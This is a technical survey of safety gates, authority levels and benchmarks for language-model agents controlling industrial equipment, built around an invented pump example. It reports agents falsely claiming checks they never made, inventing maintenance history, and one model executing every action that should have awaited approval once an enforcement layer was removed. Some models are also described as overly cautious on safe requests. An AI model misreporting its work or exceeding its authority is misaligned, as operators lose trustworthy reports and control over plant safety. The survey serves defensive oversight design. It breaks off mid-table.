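*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that unusable replies can make test results misleading. Its tests keep an action fixed and change only the evidence that someone authorised it. In one run, a small model blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks happened because the software could not read the model's reply. Only 10 of the 80 permitted requests went through. After the researchers enforced a fixed reply format, 71 permitted requests went through and still no forbidden ones.

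Offering "defer" as an option may not be enough, because models often answer questions without having the information they need. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. After extra training, one model recognised that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined in only 63.6%. Larger models may not solve this either, since *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports no improvement with size. A safer approach for a plant is to have ordinary software check that every required value is present before it queries the model.

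A deferred request also needs rules, or it could wait forever. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes recording the unresolved condition for each request, the event that will restart the check, a deadline, and what happens when the deadline passes. If P-101's agent asks to slow the pump and the standby pump's status is missing, the record might read: "Standby status unknown. Check again when the PLC reports it. After 60 seconds, refer the request to the control-room operator." When the status arrives, the software must repeat every check, because the shift supervisor may have withdrawn approval since the first one.

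### How to write machine state into a rule

A rule that depends on machine state should name the variables it uses, where their values come from, how old those values may be, and what to do when one is missing. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, a US workplace safety regulation, gives an example of such variables in its requirements for light curtains and similar devices on presses that stamp metal. The device must stop the press if part of a worker's body is in its field while the press is closing. While the press is opening, the plant may mute the device so that workers can feed and remove parts. If the device fails, it must indicate the failure and prevent another stroke until someone corrects the problem. A rule for these presses would therefore need to consider the direction of the press and whether the device works, as well as whether something is in its field.

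The same regulation helps show why the age of a reading matters. It assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second and requires the device to be at least as far from the danger as a hand would travel while the press stops. For a press that stops in 0.2 seconds, the minimum is 12.6 inches. If a language model took two seconds to approve a command, the hand could have moved 126 inches, or more than three metres, since the reading the model used. The final check on a light curtain therefore has to stay in a fast interlock.

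The age limit for a reading has to be based on how quickly the equipment can change, so slower equipment allows older readings. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, rechecked proposed actions in five simulated computer systems after eight time steps. The correct verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. They recommend that every approval record the action and conditions checked, the time of the reading, an expiry or recheck rule, and a fallback. The reading's age should be counted from when it was taken, so that it includes the model's reasoning time.

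Under OPC UA, a program can specify a maximum age for a reading, but a server that cannot meet it returns its "best effort" value instead of rejecting the request, according to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*. The program that checks the agent's command must therefore also request the timestamp and reject old values itself.

For P-101, a rule on slowing the pump to 70% speed could use the following values, with invented limits:

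| State variable | Source | Permitted age | If the value is missing or too old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pump running | Its motor signal and flow meter | 2 seconds | Defer, and refer to the control-room operator after 60 seconds |
| Standby pump under repair | Open permits in the maintenance record | Read at the time of the request | Treat the pump as out of service |
| P-101's current speed | The PLC | 2 seconds | Defer, and refer to the control-room operator after 60 seconds |
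| P-101's vibration | The bearing sensor | 30 seconds | Alert the control-room operator and have a technician measure it |

The last column differs between rows because the consequences differ. The agent can safely wait at least a minute before slowing the pump, but it should immediately tell someone that it has lost the vibration reading.

Software must also distinguish a missing value from one that is zero or false. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses separate labels for a found value, an empty search, a failed search and an out-of-date value. If the maintenance database times out, the agent has no new information about repairs to the standby pump. If the search succeeds and finds no open permit, the pump is probably assembled, but only if technicians at that plant always open a permit before taking a pump apart.

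## Checking authority and physical consequences before an agent acts

Even when a check has every value it needs about the machine, it must still determine whether the agent may give the command and what the command will do to the equipment. *ADMITBench*, a white paper that the company Refiant and Imperial College London published in August 2026, proposes a way to test language models on both questions. Two research systems for power grids simulate each command and release it only if the result stays acceptable. Their guarantees cover only the limits that someone has encoded.

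### A correct diagnosis with a wrong action

*ADMITBench* evaluates an agent's proposed action separately from its diagnosis, because an agent can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose P-101's agent correctly diagnoses a worn bearing, then proposes to slow the pump while the standby pump is disassembled. A test that graded only the diagnosis would give it full marks. The agent might instead mistake the worn bearing for an unbalanced impeller, the rotating part that moves the water, but ask a technician to measure the vibration by hand before anyone changes anything. That request is a good action even though the diagnosis is wrong.

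In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) found the first kind of failure in a simulated mixing plant with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. Two of these researchers also worked on the white paper. Monitoring software identified the fault, one language-model agent chose the next operating state, and a second agent chose which pumps and valves to switch on. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the plant needed but often switched on the degraded pump too. It completed five of its ten runs, while GPT-4.1-mini completed all ten.

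Across five kinds of fault, neither model left out a pump or valve that the chosen state required, so their only mistakes in choosing equipment were extra actions, which a ban can catch. Both models are small and old by now, and ten runs per fault is not many. But if a model can be told the fault and still give the wrong command, a plant can't assume that a model that diagnoses faults correctly will also give safe commands.

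In this system, software simulates each proposal, checks the result against the interlocks and operating limits, and sends any failures back to the model for another attempt. If no proposal passes in time, the plant's safety system takes over. With the degraded pump, only 44% of the GPT-4o-mini runs that needed a correction recovered, so the model was often repeating its error despite the feedback.

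### The action record and the plant profile

*ADMITBench* turns a model's reply into an action record with fixed fields. For P-101, a record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Slow P-101 to 70% speed |
| Diagnosis | Worn bearing |
| Evidence | 9.2 mm/s at 15:00, from the bearing sensor |
| Checks made | Standby pump running at 14:59 |
| Authority | May propose; the shift supervisor must approve |
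| Confidence | 80% |
| Way back | Return to full speed if cooling flow drops below 80% |
| Audit trail | Links to the sensor data and the procedure |

An evaluator program compares the record with a plant profile, which consists of four files. One identifies the profile and links the other three, one describes the equipment and its operating states, one sets out the hazards and safety limits, and one holds the procedures and test cases, including when to escalate. Each profile has a version number, so an engineer who runs the same record against the same version gets the same verdict, although an error in the profile can make that verdict wrong every time.

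The profile also reflects how much authority the plant has given the agent:

| Level | What the agent may do | Example for P-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory (A0) | Explain, prioritise, recommend checks and suggest escalation | Tell the operator that the bearing is wearing out |
| Supervised (A1) | Propose limited corrections for a human to approve | Ask the shift supervisor to approve a lower speed |
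| Constrained autonomous (A2) | Propose actions from a fixed list, within set operating limits | Lower the speed to no less than 90% |

During an incident, the agent's authority can shrink, for example because its evidence has become unreliable, but it can't grow because the model requests more. This seems right, because exceeding that authority is easiest to justify in an emergency, when sensors are also most likely to be wrong. If P-101's vibration signal froze, the plant could reduce the agent's authority from supervised to advisory until a technician had checked the sensor.

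The framework tests proposals offline and does not control anything, so a working plant would still need to enforce the levels outside the model, as AgenticRei does with its policies. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, did this for the control room of a simulated transmission grid. Their enforcement layer upheld four safety rules in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. When they removed it, the same model carried out every action that should have waited for approval, so the layer, not the model, had been holding those actions back. The layer also uses the underlying calculations to fill in every number the operator sees, so the model cannot invent one.

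### Gates that a good score cannot open

The evaluator puts each record through five gates, and failing any one of them makes the record ineligible:

| Gate | What it checks | A failure at P-101 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the profile | The record does not name a pump |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | The vibration reading has not changed since morning |
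| T2 | The agent understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision over | The agent ignores the reactor's need for cooling |
| T3 | Authority, procedure, preconditions and a way to recover | Nobody has approved the lower speed |
| T4 | The physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period | Cooling flow drops to 70% |

T5 ranks eligible actions by usefulness, and T6 preserves the information a reviewer needs to reconstruct the verdict. Neither of these further tiers affects eligibility. The report lists every failed check because one record can have several faults.

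"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as actions, so an agent with doubtful evidence can pass by asking for a second measurement before it finds the exact cause of the fault. If the test rewarded only corrections, developers would learn to build agents that always correct something.

An agent could try to exploit this by escalating everything. T4 limits this because it also covers unsafe delay. If P-101's bearing would fail in four minutes, "hold for ten minutes" should not pass. The profile or the evaluator's settings determine the period T4 covers, so the model cannot pass by choosing one that ends before the damage begins.

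### Case D03, where the agent has to escalate

One of the two plant profiles describes a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. In its case D03, a mismatch of authority means the agent has to escalate instead of manipulating the plant directly. The white paper gives no other details of the case, so those below are invented.

The pressure in the column is rising because the condenser at the top has lost some of its cooling water. The agent identifies the cause from good readings and instructs the control system to cut the column's heating steam by 20%. The record passes T0 to T2 because it is complete, the evidence is valid, and the agent has interpreted the hazard correctly. A simulation for T4 also shows the pressure falling. But the record fails T3 because the agent has only advisory authority and may not issue such an instruction.

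Without the gates, a weighted score could still favour the unauthorised steam cut over escalating to the operator. For eligible actions, the framework weights evidence at 0.15, hazard understanding at 0.15, admissibility at 0.20, physical consequences at 0.30 and usefulness at 0.20. With these weights, the steam cut would score zero for admissibility and full marks for everything else, for a total of 0.80. Escalating might get full marks for the first three, 0.6 for consequences because the operator needs a few minutes to respond, and 0.5 for usefulness, for a total of 0.78.

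The gates prevent this by not scoring the steam cut, because even a score of zero would place it on the same scale as the permitted actions.

In the record that passes, the agent sends the operator the readings, the suspected cause and the option of cutting the steam. The operator may well make the same cut. If the operator does not answer, the agent gains no additional authority, so it needs a fallback duty, such as calling the shift supervisor.

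*ADMITBench* reports no results for any language model. Its other profile covers a chemical reactor, and both profiles come from the same project. Its developers plan to test whether the method carries over to the Tennessee Eastman process, a much larger simulated plant, without changes to the evaluator. Until someone publishes results, the framework is best read as a careful specification of what to ask. It doesn't estimate how often models diagnose a fault correctly and then propose an inadmissible action.

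### Trying each command on a copy of the grid

T4 needs a prediction of what a command will do. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate that produces one for a test grid with 14 junctions, five generators and 20 branches, which are the lines and transformers that connect the junctions. An agent can ask to change a generator's output, open a branch, disconnect some of the customers' demand, or do nothing. For each request, the software takes four steps:

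1. It checks the form of the command, such as whether the generator exists and the number is in range.
2. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the new flows.
3. It checks that the grid is still connected, that every branch and generator is within its limits, and that the disconnected demand stays within set budgets, including one for critical customers.
4. It releases the command only if every check succeeds. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the broken limits, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

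Let x be the current state, a the command, f(x, a) the state that the simulation predicts, and S the set of states within all the encoded limits. The gate releases a well-formed command only if f(x, a) is in S. Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every command passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
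3. The simulation exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

The proof is that a released command has a predicted state in S, and by the third assumption the real state matches the prediction. Plant staff can test the first two assumptions by trying to send a command around the gate, but no simulator fully meets the third.

A simulation still has an advantage over a list of rules because it can block unsafe actions that nobody thought to forbid. At P-101, someone had to think to forbid lowering the pump's speed while the standby pump's seal was being changed. A simulation with the single limit "cooling flow must stay at 80% or more" would block slowing the pump to 70% whenever the standby pump was unavailable, whatever the reason.

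But the guarantee covers only the limits in S. The calculation Rafy uses is a standard simplification that tracks power flows and connections and treats voltage as constant. A command that pushed a town's voltage below its permitted range could therefore pass every check without invalidating the proof. The gate also doesn't account for what happens in the seconds after a switch, failures that spread, or outdated information about which branches are connected. A gate for P-101 would have the same kind of gap if its limits left out the outlet pipe's resonance at 70% speed.

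The gate also checks each command against a single snapshot of the plant, so it offers no protection if technicians dismantle the standby pump just after P-101 slows. The pump's SLEEC rules have the same gap. A plant could reduce this risk by simulating the technicians' planned steps as well as the agent's.

### What zero unsafe releases proved

In one test, a random program stood in for a manipulated language model and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check on the form of the commands released all 421, and the simulation gate released none. However, Rafy labeled commands as unsafe using the same model, state and limits that the gate used to judge them. Rafy acknowledges that the gate's result therefore confirms only that the software follows its own rule.

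A second test was more revealing because the "real" grid differed from the gate's model. Each percentage is the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Demand readings wrong by up to this much | Real branch ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more harm than wrong demand readings because the ratings all erred in the dangerous direction, while the demand readings erred in both directions and partly cancelled out. If the model lists a line at 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80, a command that sends 90 megawatts through it passes the check and overloads the line by 12.5%. A plant with limited time to verify its simulator should therefore start with the equipment limits, particularly any that nobody has revised since the equipment was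 new.

### Why adding up violations goes wrong

Rafy's gate requires every limit to hold after each command, which is reasonable while the grid is operating normally. But if an overloaded line needs two commands to recover, the gate would refuse the first because it leaves the line overloaded. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation on a simulated distribution grid, with a language model proposing commands one at a time.

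Problems can arise if the rule is relaxed to accept any command that lowers the total amount by which limits are exceeded. In an invented example, a power line may carry up to 100% of its rating, and the voltage at a nearby factory may be at most 105% of normal.

| | Line loading | Voltage | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 120% | 103% | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Command A: switch on a large capacitor bank | 106% | 111% | 6 + 6 = 12 |
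| Command B: reduce the factory's demand | 112% | 104% | 12 + 0 = 12 |

The capacitor bank reduces the current in the line but raises the voltage. Command A therefore relieves the line but exposes the factory's equipment to a voltage it may not tolerate. Command B leaves the line overloaded but makes nothing worse. Both commands have a total of 12, so no cutoff on the total can accept B and reject A.

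Counting each point of excess voltage ten times would make the gate reject command A, whose total would be 66, but it would also make the gate accept some commands that overload a line. Suppose the voltage is 107% and the line is at 95%, for a total of 20. A command that lowers the voltage to 105.5% and raises the line's loading to 110% brings the total down to 15, so the gate would accept it, even though the line was not overloaded before.

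Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can avoid this. Suppose one state exceeds the line limit by 20 but stays within the voltage limit, and another exceeds both limits by 6. Moving from the first to the second breaks the voltage limit, and moving back makes the line's overload worse. Any score has to rank one state as no worse than the other, so a gate that uses the score will allow at least one of these moves.

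Their own rule keeps the limits separate. A command may leave a limit broken, but it may not break a new one or make a broken one materially worse, with an allowance of about 5%. They compared the rules on 42,410 physically unsafe actions in states where voltage or line limits, or both, could be at stake:

| Rule for accepting an action | Unsafe actions accepted |
|---|---|
| The total excess must not rise | 17,200 (40.6%) |
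| The best of several other single scores to the worst | 41.6% to 53.6% |
| No new limit may be broken, however bad the existing excesses become | 26,817 (63.2%) |
| No new limit broken and no broken limit materially worse | 0 |

The third rule did worst because it doesn't account for how far a limit is exceeded. If two lines each exceed their limits by 10, a command can change the excesses to 19 and 0.1 without breaking a new limit. The total excess falls from 20 to 19.1, but one overload nearly doubles.

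The researchers built this collection of unsafe actions to compare the rules, so the 40.6% is not an estimate of how often an agent would get a dangerous command past a summed score. The zero follows almost by definition, since the rule directly tests for new and worsening violations. The count does show that a single score fails on many of these actions, not just on a contrived pair of numbers.

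Keeping the limits separate also allowed recovery in all 21 attempts, compared with nine for the best version of the summed score. The rule that required full recovery after each command allowed none, because it blocked the first step of every attempt. In a larger set of 120 attempts, separate limits allowed recovery in all 120, the summed score in 96, and the full-recovery rule in none.

### When every option makes something worse

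Separate limits cannot resolve a conflict in which correcting one violation worsens another. Suppose P-101's vibration is at 9.5 mm/s against a limit of 9, while cooling flow is at 75% against a minimum of 80%. Speeding the pump up worsens the vibration, and slowing it down reduces the flow, so the rule would refuse any substantial change in speed. Zhou and colleagues found a permitted way to recover in all 689 of the two-violation scenarios they examined, but they had selected scenarios from which recovery was possible.

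Someone then has to decide which limit matters more. With a summed score, whoever chose the weights made that decision long before the incident. It is better to refer the decision to the control-room operator, as with the pump's conflicting SLEEC rules.

The 5% allowance applies to each command, so an excess could grow by up to 48% over eight commands (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). An overload of 20 points could become one of nearly 30, even though every command was permitted. A plant could prevent this by also comparing each result with the state at the start of the incident.

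### When the records behind the simulation are wrong

The guarantee for separate limits again assumes that the real system behaves like the simulated one. A second check does not help much if it relies on the same faulty records as the agent. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage. A gate simulated the request using the utility's records and tested the data for inconsistencies.

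Xia then introduced the kinds of record errors that utilities make by accident. One installation was listed on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, a line had 60% more impedance than the records showed, or an inverter's voltage control was off when the register listed it as on. The table gives the share of unsafe requests each gate approved and, with correct records, the share of safe requests it rejected.

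| Gate | Wrong phase | Wrong impedance | Wrong inverter setting | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with data tests | 42% | 24% | 12% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 13% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% voltage margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent meter readings and a trial step | 12% | 10% | 3% | 22% |

The last gate starts with voltage readings from customers' meters near the affected installations instead of the utility's estimate. It then applies a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured change with the predicted one. If they differ too much, it rejects the rest.

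Against these accidental errors, the 0.5% margin stopped more unsafe requests than the meters did, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones. Xia designed the independent readings largely to counter deliberate tampering, against which margins performed much worse. All the requests in the test were also within 1% of the voltage limit, where any margin is likely to reject many safe requests. A plant that normally runs well inside its limits can probably use a margin without rejecting so many. For instance, P-101's simulation could require a predicted flow of 85% and still allow most useful changes in speed.

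Wrong phases remained the hardest error to catch because the utility used the same phase labels for its meters, so the gate assigned accurate readings to the wrong wire. A similar error could happen at P-101 if a drawing swapped the flow meters of the two pumps. The agent and the simulator would make the same mistake, and a reading from the "standby" meter would appear to confirm their result.

A simple program that trusted the simulation caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase. Three Claude models, which could read the meters and try a small step first, caused violations in four, one and none of the same cases, without any gate. They checked the readings on their own initiative. The numbers are small, and the models were so cautious that they carried out only 68% to 76% of the export requested in safe cases. P-101's agent should still be given the measurements that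 might contradict a simulation result, along with the result itself.

### Faults and procedures that nobody modelled

Wrong numbers can be corrected, but Vyas and colleagues point out that a simulator can only test an action against faults that someone modelled beforehand. If P-101's simulator includes worn bearings but not loose mounting bolts, it will predict that a lower speed reduces the vibration. With a loose bolt, the pump might shake harder at 70% speed than at full speed, but the simulator would report no problem because the bolts in its model are tight.

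Missing procedures and incorrect safety limits in a plant profile can also produce misleading verdicts, as the white paper acknowledges. If the profile for D03 omitted the limit on the agent's authority, the steam cut would pass T3. Conversely, a profile that listed a retired supervisor as the only person who can approve a change would block every proposal. Plants already have a procedure for approving equipment modifications, and they could require staff to update and recheck the profile before closing each one.

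A trial step can reveal some faults missing from the simulation because it tests the pump itself. The rule for lowering P-101's speed might read, with invented limits: "The agent may slow P-101 only if the shift supervisor has approved the change and the simulation predicts a cooling flow of at least 85%. It must first lower the speed by five percentage points and wait 60 seconds. If the measured flow differs from the prediction by more than two percentage points, or vibration has risen, the agent must restore the previous speed and alert the control-room operator within 10 seconds."

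The supervisor's approval has to cover both reducing the pump's speed and restoring it. Otherwise, a policy engine that denies by default would let the agent slow the pump but block it from undoing the change.

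## Whether maintenance agents can carry out their duties, measured by AssetOpsBench

A duty to monitor P-101 and raise alerts does no good if the agent cannot carry it out or reports checks it never made. Simulating commands cannot reveal either failure. The most relevant evidence comes from AssetOpsBench, a set of maintenance tasks IBM developed to test language-model agents. In 2025 the best agents completed about two-thirds of the tasks, and in some runs the agent claimed a success that its own log did not support.

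### Four chillers and eleven years of work orders

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four chillers and two air handling units, which blow cooled air through a building. It includes 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how parts fail and what signs they give, and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. The sensor data still has its gaps and flat stretches, because most of them came from machines that were idle. Technicians often wrote work orders after the event, so the dates do not always match the readings.

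The researchers worked with reliability engineers to write 141 scenarios, each a question in an operator's words. Specialised agents fetch sensor data, match kinds of failure to sensors, forecast readings and analyse work orders. Of the scenarios, 99 require only one agent and 42 require several. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that the public collection had grown to 467 scenarios by May 2026. The additions include 120 scenarios on monitoring rules, 75 on remaining life and fault classification, and 32 on hydraulic pumps and compressors.

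Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, grades the answers. It receives the question, an expert's description of a correct response, the agent's recorded steps and its final answer. It then judges whether the agent completed the task, used the right data and reached a correct result. AssetOpsBench uses this model because it agreed with human experts more often than GPT-4.1 did, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 69% of the time. The judge does not look up the sensor data itself, so it can more easily catch a claim that contradicts the agent's log than an error in the log.

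### A forecast for an idle chiller

Scenario 507 asks how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The agent has to find the chiller, pick the sensor for power input and retrieve its history. That sensor read 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the chiller was off. The correct answer is that there is not enough data for a forecast.

An agent can easily go wrong after retrieving the data. If it passes the zeros to a forecasting program without checking them, the program may still return numbers, and the agent might report that Chiller 9 will use no energy that week. Its log would show the right chiller and sensor, and a forecast that ran without an error. Patel and colleagues warn about this kind of spurious forecast but don't attribute it to a particular run.

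Scenario 511 is almost the same, but the forecast is for the following week and uses data from the week of 27 April. The expected answer is a finished forecast, which suggests that the chiller was running again and that a forecast of zero for 507 would have been badly wrong. To pass both scenarios, an agent has to decline 507 and produce a forecast for 511. The light-curtain commands also included similar requests that needed opposite answers.

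A vibration reading of 0.0 mm/s on pump P-101 is below the alert limit, but it doesn't show that the bearing is healthy, because the pump may have stopped or the sensor may have failed. The duty to monitor should therefore require the agent to confirm that the pump is running before it treats a low reading as healthy.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the scenarios when a supervising agent called the specialised agents one at a time. When the system had to write a complete plan first, GPT-4.1 completed 38% and no model exceeded 46%. This is unsurprising for a case like 507, since a plan written before anyone has seen the data can't account for an idle chiller. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59% to 66% when the specialised agents could ask the supervising agent for clarification.

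These models are now old, so their scores are mainly useful for showing which duties were hard. Work orders were the hardest for small models. Granite 3.3 8B handled 15 of 20 sensor questions but only 2 of 36 work-order questions. Results also varied between machines, and the completion rate was 26.7% on 15 extra scenarios about a metro train's compressor.

The newest comparable results come from a separate test, *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which has 99 scenarios on equipment such as aircraft engines, bearings, gearboxes and batteries. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%, both below the paper's 85% threshold for unsupervised use. That threshold seems low for a duty to warn people, since an agent could meet it and still fail 15 tasks in 100. Most failures involved the order of the steps, including stopping too early. When agents had to find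 the relevant data themselves, their success rate fell by 21.3 percentage points. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test contains no pumps, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about P-101.

Choosing the right repair is also difficult. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 29 models on recommending maintenance actions based on monitoring rules. Only five models got more than half right on a harder version with more wrong options.

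A high score may not carry over to new tasks either. IBM held a competition on AssetOpsBench in autumn 2025 in which every entry used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares how 13 teams' systems for carrying out plans scored on public and hidden scenarios. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team that led on the public scenarios dropped from about 73% to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%. Each set had only 11 scenarios, so luck explains some of these changes. A plant choosing an agent should still test it on maintenance records the vendor has never seen.

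### Claims that the log does not support

Patel and colleagues also examined 881 recorded runs of the original benchmark. They sorted the failures into 14 known types, then used a language model to name up to two new types per run. The table lists the three new types they report, with invented examples for P-101.

| New failure type | Cases | Share of new failures | Example for P-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
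| Ineffective error recovery | 160 | About 31% | The historian times out, and the agent repeats the same request until it gives up |
| Overstated completion | 122 | 23.8% | The agent writes "bearing checked" after the request failed |
| Extraneous or ambiguous output | 110 | 21.4% | The alert mentions three pumps and does not make clear which one is failing |

The 31% is calculated from a total of about 513 new failures, which the published percentages imply. False claims of completion make up 23.8% of those failures, not 23.8% of runs. If each of the 122 cases came from a different run, about 14% of runs would contain a false claim. The true figure could be higher, because the limit of two new types per run may have hidden some cases, or lower if the model that named the failures made mistakes.

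Even a much lower rate would be serious for a duty to monitor. If a request fails but the agent reports the check as complete, staff have no reason to measure the vibration by hand, as they would if it had reported the failure, so the plant is worse off than with no agent.

Some developers unintentionally make this problem more likely. In the competition, the most common design for carrying out plans caught errors and continued with whatever results it had. Patel and colleagues found it in 28.9% of the programs submitted for that task. The design is sensible if the final report lists what is missing. But if an agent is responsible for 50 pumps and its request for one pump's data fails, a report of "all pumps checked" is false.

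Agents showed the same weakness, more severely, in the competition's work-order scenarios. These were the three hardest scenarios in both the public and the hidden set, and the hallucination rate, which measures made-up content, was above 73% in each. An agent that invents a bearing replacement in P-101's history could dismiss a real warning sign as a new part settling in.

### What a knowledge graph changed

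Mandarapu and Kunkunuru argue that many of these failures come from how the data are stored. In AssetOpsBench, the agent works with separate documents and has to count and combine records itself. They moved the data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores things such as pumps, sensors and failures together with the named links between them. The language model then only translates the question into a database query. For example, the database can find which sensors reveal overheating by following one type of link, and it can count last year's alerts exactly.

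With this change, GPT-4 passed 82% of 139 scenarios, compared with 65% for the original design. The gain looks smaller under IBM's own grading criteria, where GPT-4.1 with the graph scored 71% for task completion against IBM's 65%, though different judges produced the two scores. It scored only 51% for using the right data, against 77% for IBM's version, because the graph cannot make forecasts and the forecasting scenarios scored zero.

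The first version of the graph system passed 55% of the scenarios, fewer than the original design, partly because the model had received the wrong data field names. The researchers revised the instructions twice while testing on the same scenarios, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other questions. They are also affiliated with the company behind the graph database. Their results are good evidence that a model does better when a database does the counting, but weaker evidence of how much better.

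The researchers also report 99% on the 139 scenarios and 100% on all 467, but these figures come from programs written in advance for the benchmark's question types, with no language model. Of the 139 answers, 53 did not use the graph. The researchers acknowledge that running such programs is a different task from working out an answer independently.

Another experiment used 88 scenarios about ten types of equipment that the graph did not cover. A language model added the missing kinds of failure, each labelled as coming from a model, and 81.8% of the resulting answers passed. The weakest results, such as five of nine answers passing for electric motors, came from kinds of failure that the model had left out. Such omissions are the more dangerous error for a monitoring agent, because the agent may never look for a failure missing from its list.

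### A diagnosis that lapses after re-greasing

Even complete data can mislead an agent for a while after a repair. *Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a format for recording what an agent may conclude about a specific problem and when it may not draw those conclusions. A domain expert must approve each card before an agent can treat it as authoritative.

The example is a damaged bearing in a wind turbine's gearbox. Under the card, the agent may diagnose this damage if vibration at a characteristic frequency is above 2 g, the lubricant contains more than 15 parts per million of iron particles, and both readings are rising. But if someone re-greased the bearing within the past 48 hours, the vibration signal is unreliable, so the card no longer applies. The agent must then pass the case to a human instead of recommending that a crew go out.

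This exception is better than the one that cancels the alert for P-101's start-up vibration, because it only stops the agent from making the diagnosis. Someone is still told about the signal, which matters since technicians sometimes grease a bearing because it sounds bad.

The exception works only if the agent knows about the re-greasing. If a technician records it three days late, as could easily happen with work orders like those in AssetOpsBench, the card will appear to apply throughout the 48 hours. The card is also slightly inconsistent, because it states its conditions both as a pattern and as a formal rule, and the formal rule requires only that the iron count is rising, without the limit of 15. At a count of 5 and rising, only the formal rule would be met. The re-greasing condition appears only in plain language, so a program that checked the formal rule alone would miss it.

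The card also doesn't specify which human must respond or by when. A version for P-101, with invented times, might read: "If vibration exceeds 7 mm/s within 48 hours of re-greasing, the agent must not diagnose a worn bearing. It must alert the engineer on shift within 10 seconds, mention the re-greasing and request a manual measurement within four hours. When the 48 hours end, it must assess the bearing again. Technicians must record re-greasing before they leave the pump." Ferreira has built prototype cards but doesn't report testing whether they improve agents' decisions.

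### How many alerts are true when failures are rare

Even a low rate of false alarms can make most of an agent's alerts false, as with the 20 generators in the agencies' guidance. The share of alerts that are true is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of checks in which the bearing is failing, s is the share of those checks that lead to an alert, and f is the share of checks on a healthy bearing that lead to one.

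Suppose a plant has 100 pumps like P-101 and the agent makes one decision a week about each, or 5,200 decisions a year. In 20 of those decisions, the pump's bearing is failing. The table compares three alert limits, and all the numbers are invented.

| Alert limit | Failing bearings caught | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm/s | 19 (95%) | 1 | 259 (5% of healthy checks) | 7% |
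| 7 mm/s | 18 (90%) | 2 | 52 (1%) | 26% |
| 9 mm/s | 12 (60%) | 8 | 5 (0.1%) | 71% |

With an alert threshold of 7 mm/s, the agent correctly classifies 99% of healthy bearings and 90% of failing ones, but three in four alerts are false because few bearings are failing. A test with equal numbers of healthy and failing bearings would hide this problem, since 99% of its alerts would be true. Engineers who usually find nothing wrong may start responding more slowly, even though one false alert a week is far from an alarm flood.

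Raising the limit to 9 mm/s makes each alert more likely to be correct, but eight failures go undetected. If a needless inspection costs €500 and a missed failure €50,000, the yearly cost is about €180,000 at 6 mm/s, €126,000 at 7 mm/s and €403,000 at 9 mm/s.

A better rule would use a low limit and a second measurement. Above 6 mm/s, the agent requests a manual measurement, and it alerts the engineer if the result confirms the problem or if nobody has measured within four hours. Suppose the manual measurement confirms 95% of failing bearings and wrongly confirms 5% of healthy ones. If technicians always measure in time, the engineer receives 18 true alerts and 13 false ones, so 58% are true. The agent catches as many failures as with a 7 mm/s limit, but technicians must take about five manual measurements a week. This assumes that the two measurements err independently, which would not hold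 if, say, a loose mounting bolt affected both.

The share of true alerts also changes over the year. Zhou and Patel found that Chiller 9's corrective repairs in 2017 clustered in summer. If 15 of the 20 failing bearings in the example occurred in 13 summer weeks, about half of the alerts at 7 mm/s would be true in summer, but only one in ten in the rest of the year. A plant could therefore require an immediate alert in summer but a second measurement first in winter.

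False reports of completion add failures that no choice of limit can prevent. If the agent skipped one check in 20 but reported it as done, it would skip 260 checks a year and miss, on average, one of the 20 failing bearings. The log entry for that bearing would look the same as one for a healthy pump.

### What should count as proof of monitoring

Registering a duty does not discharge it, and the agent's own log is not enough proof, so each claim needs matching evidence from a system that the agent cannot write to:

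| The agent's claim | Proof to require | What the proof would reveal |
|---|---|---|
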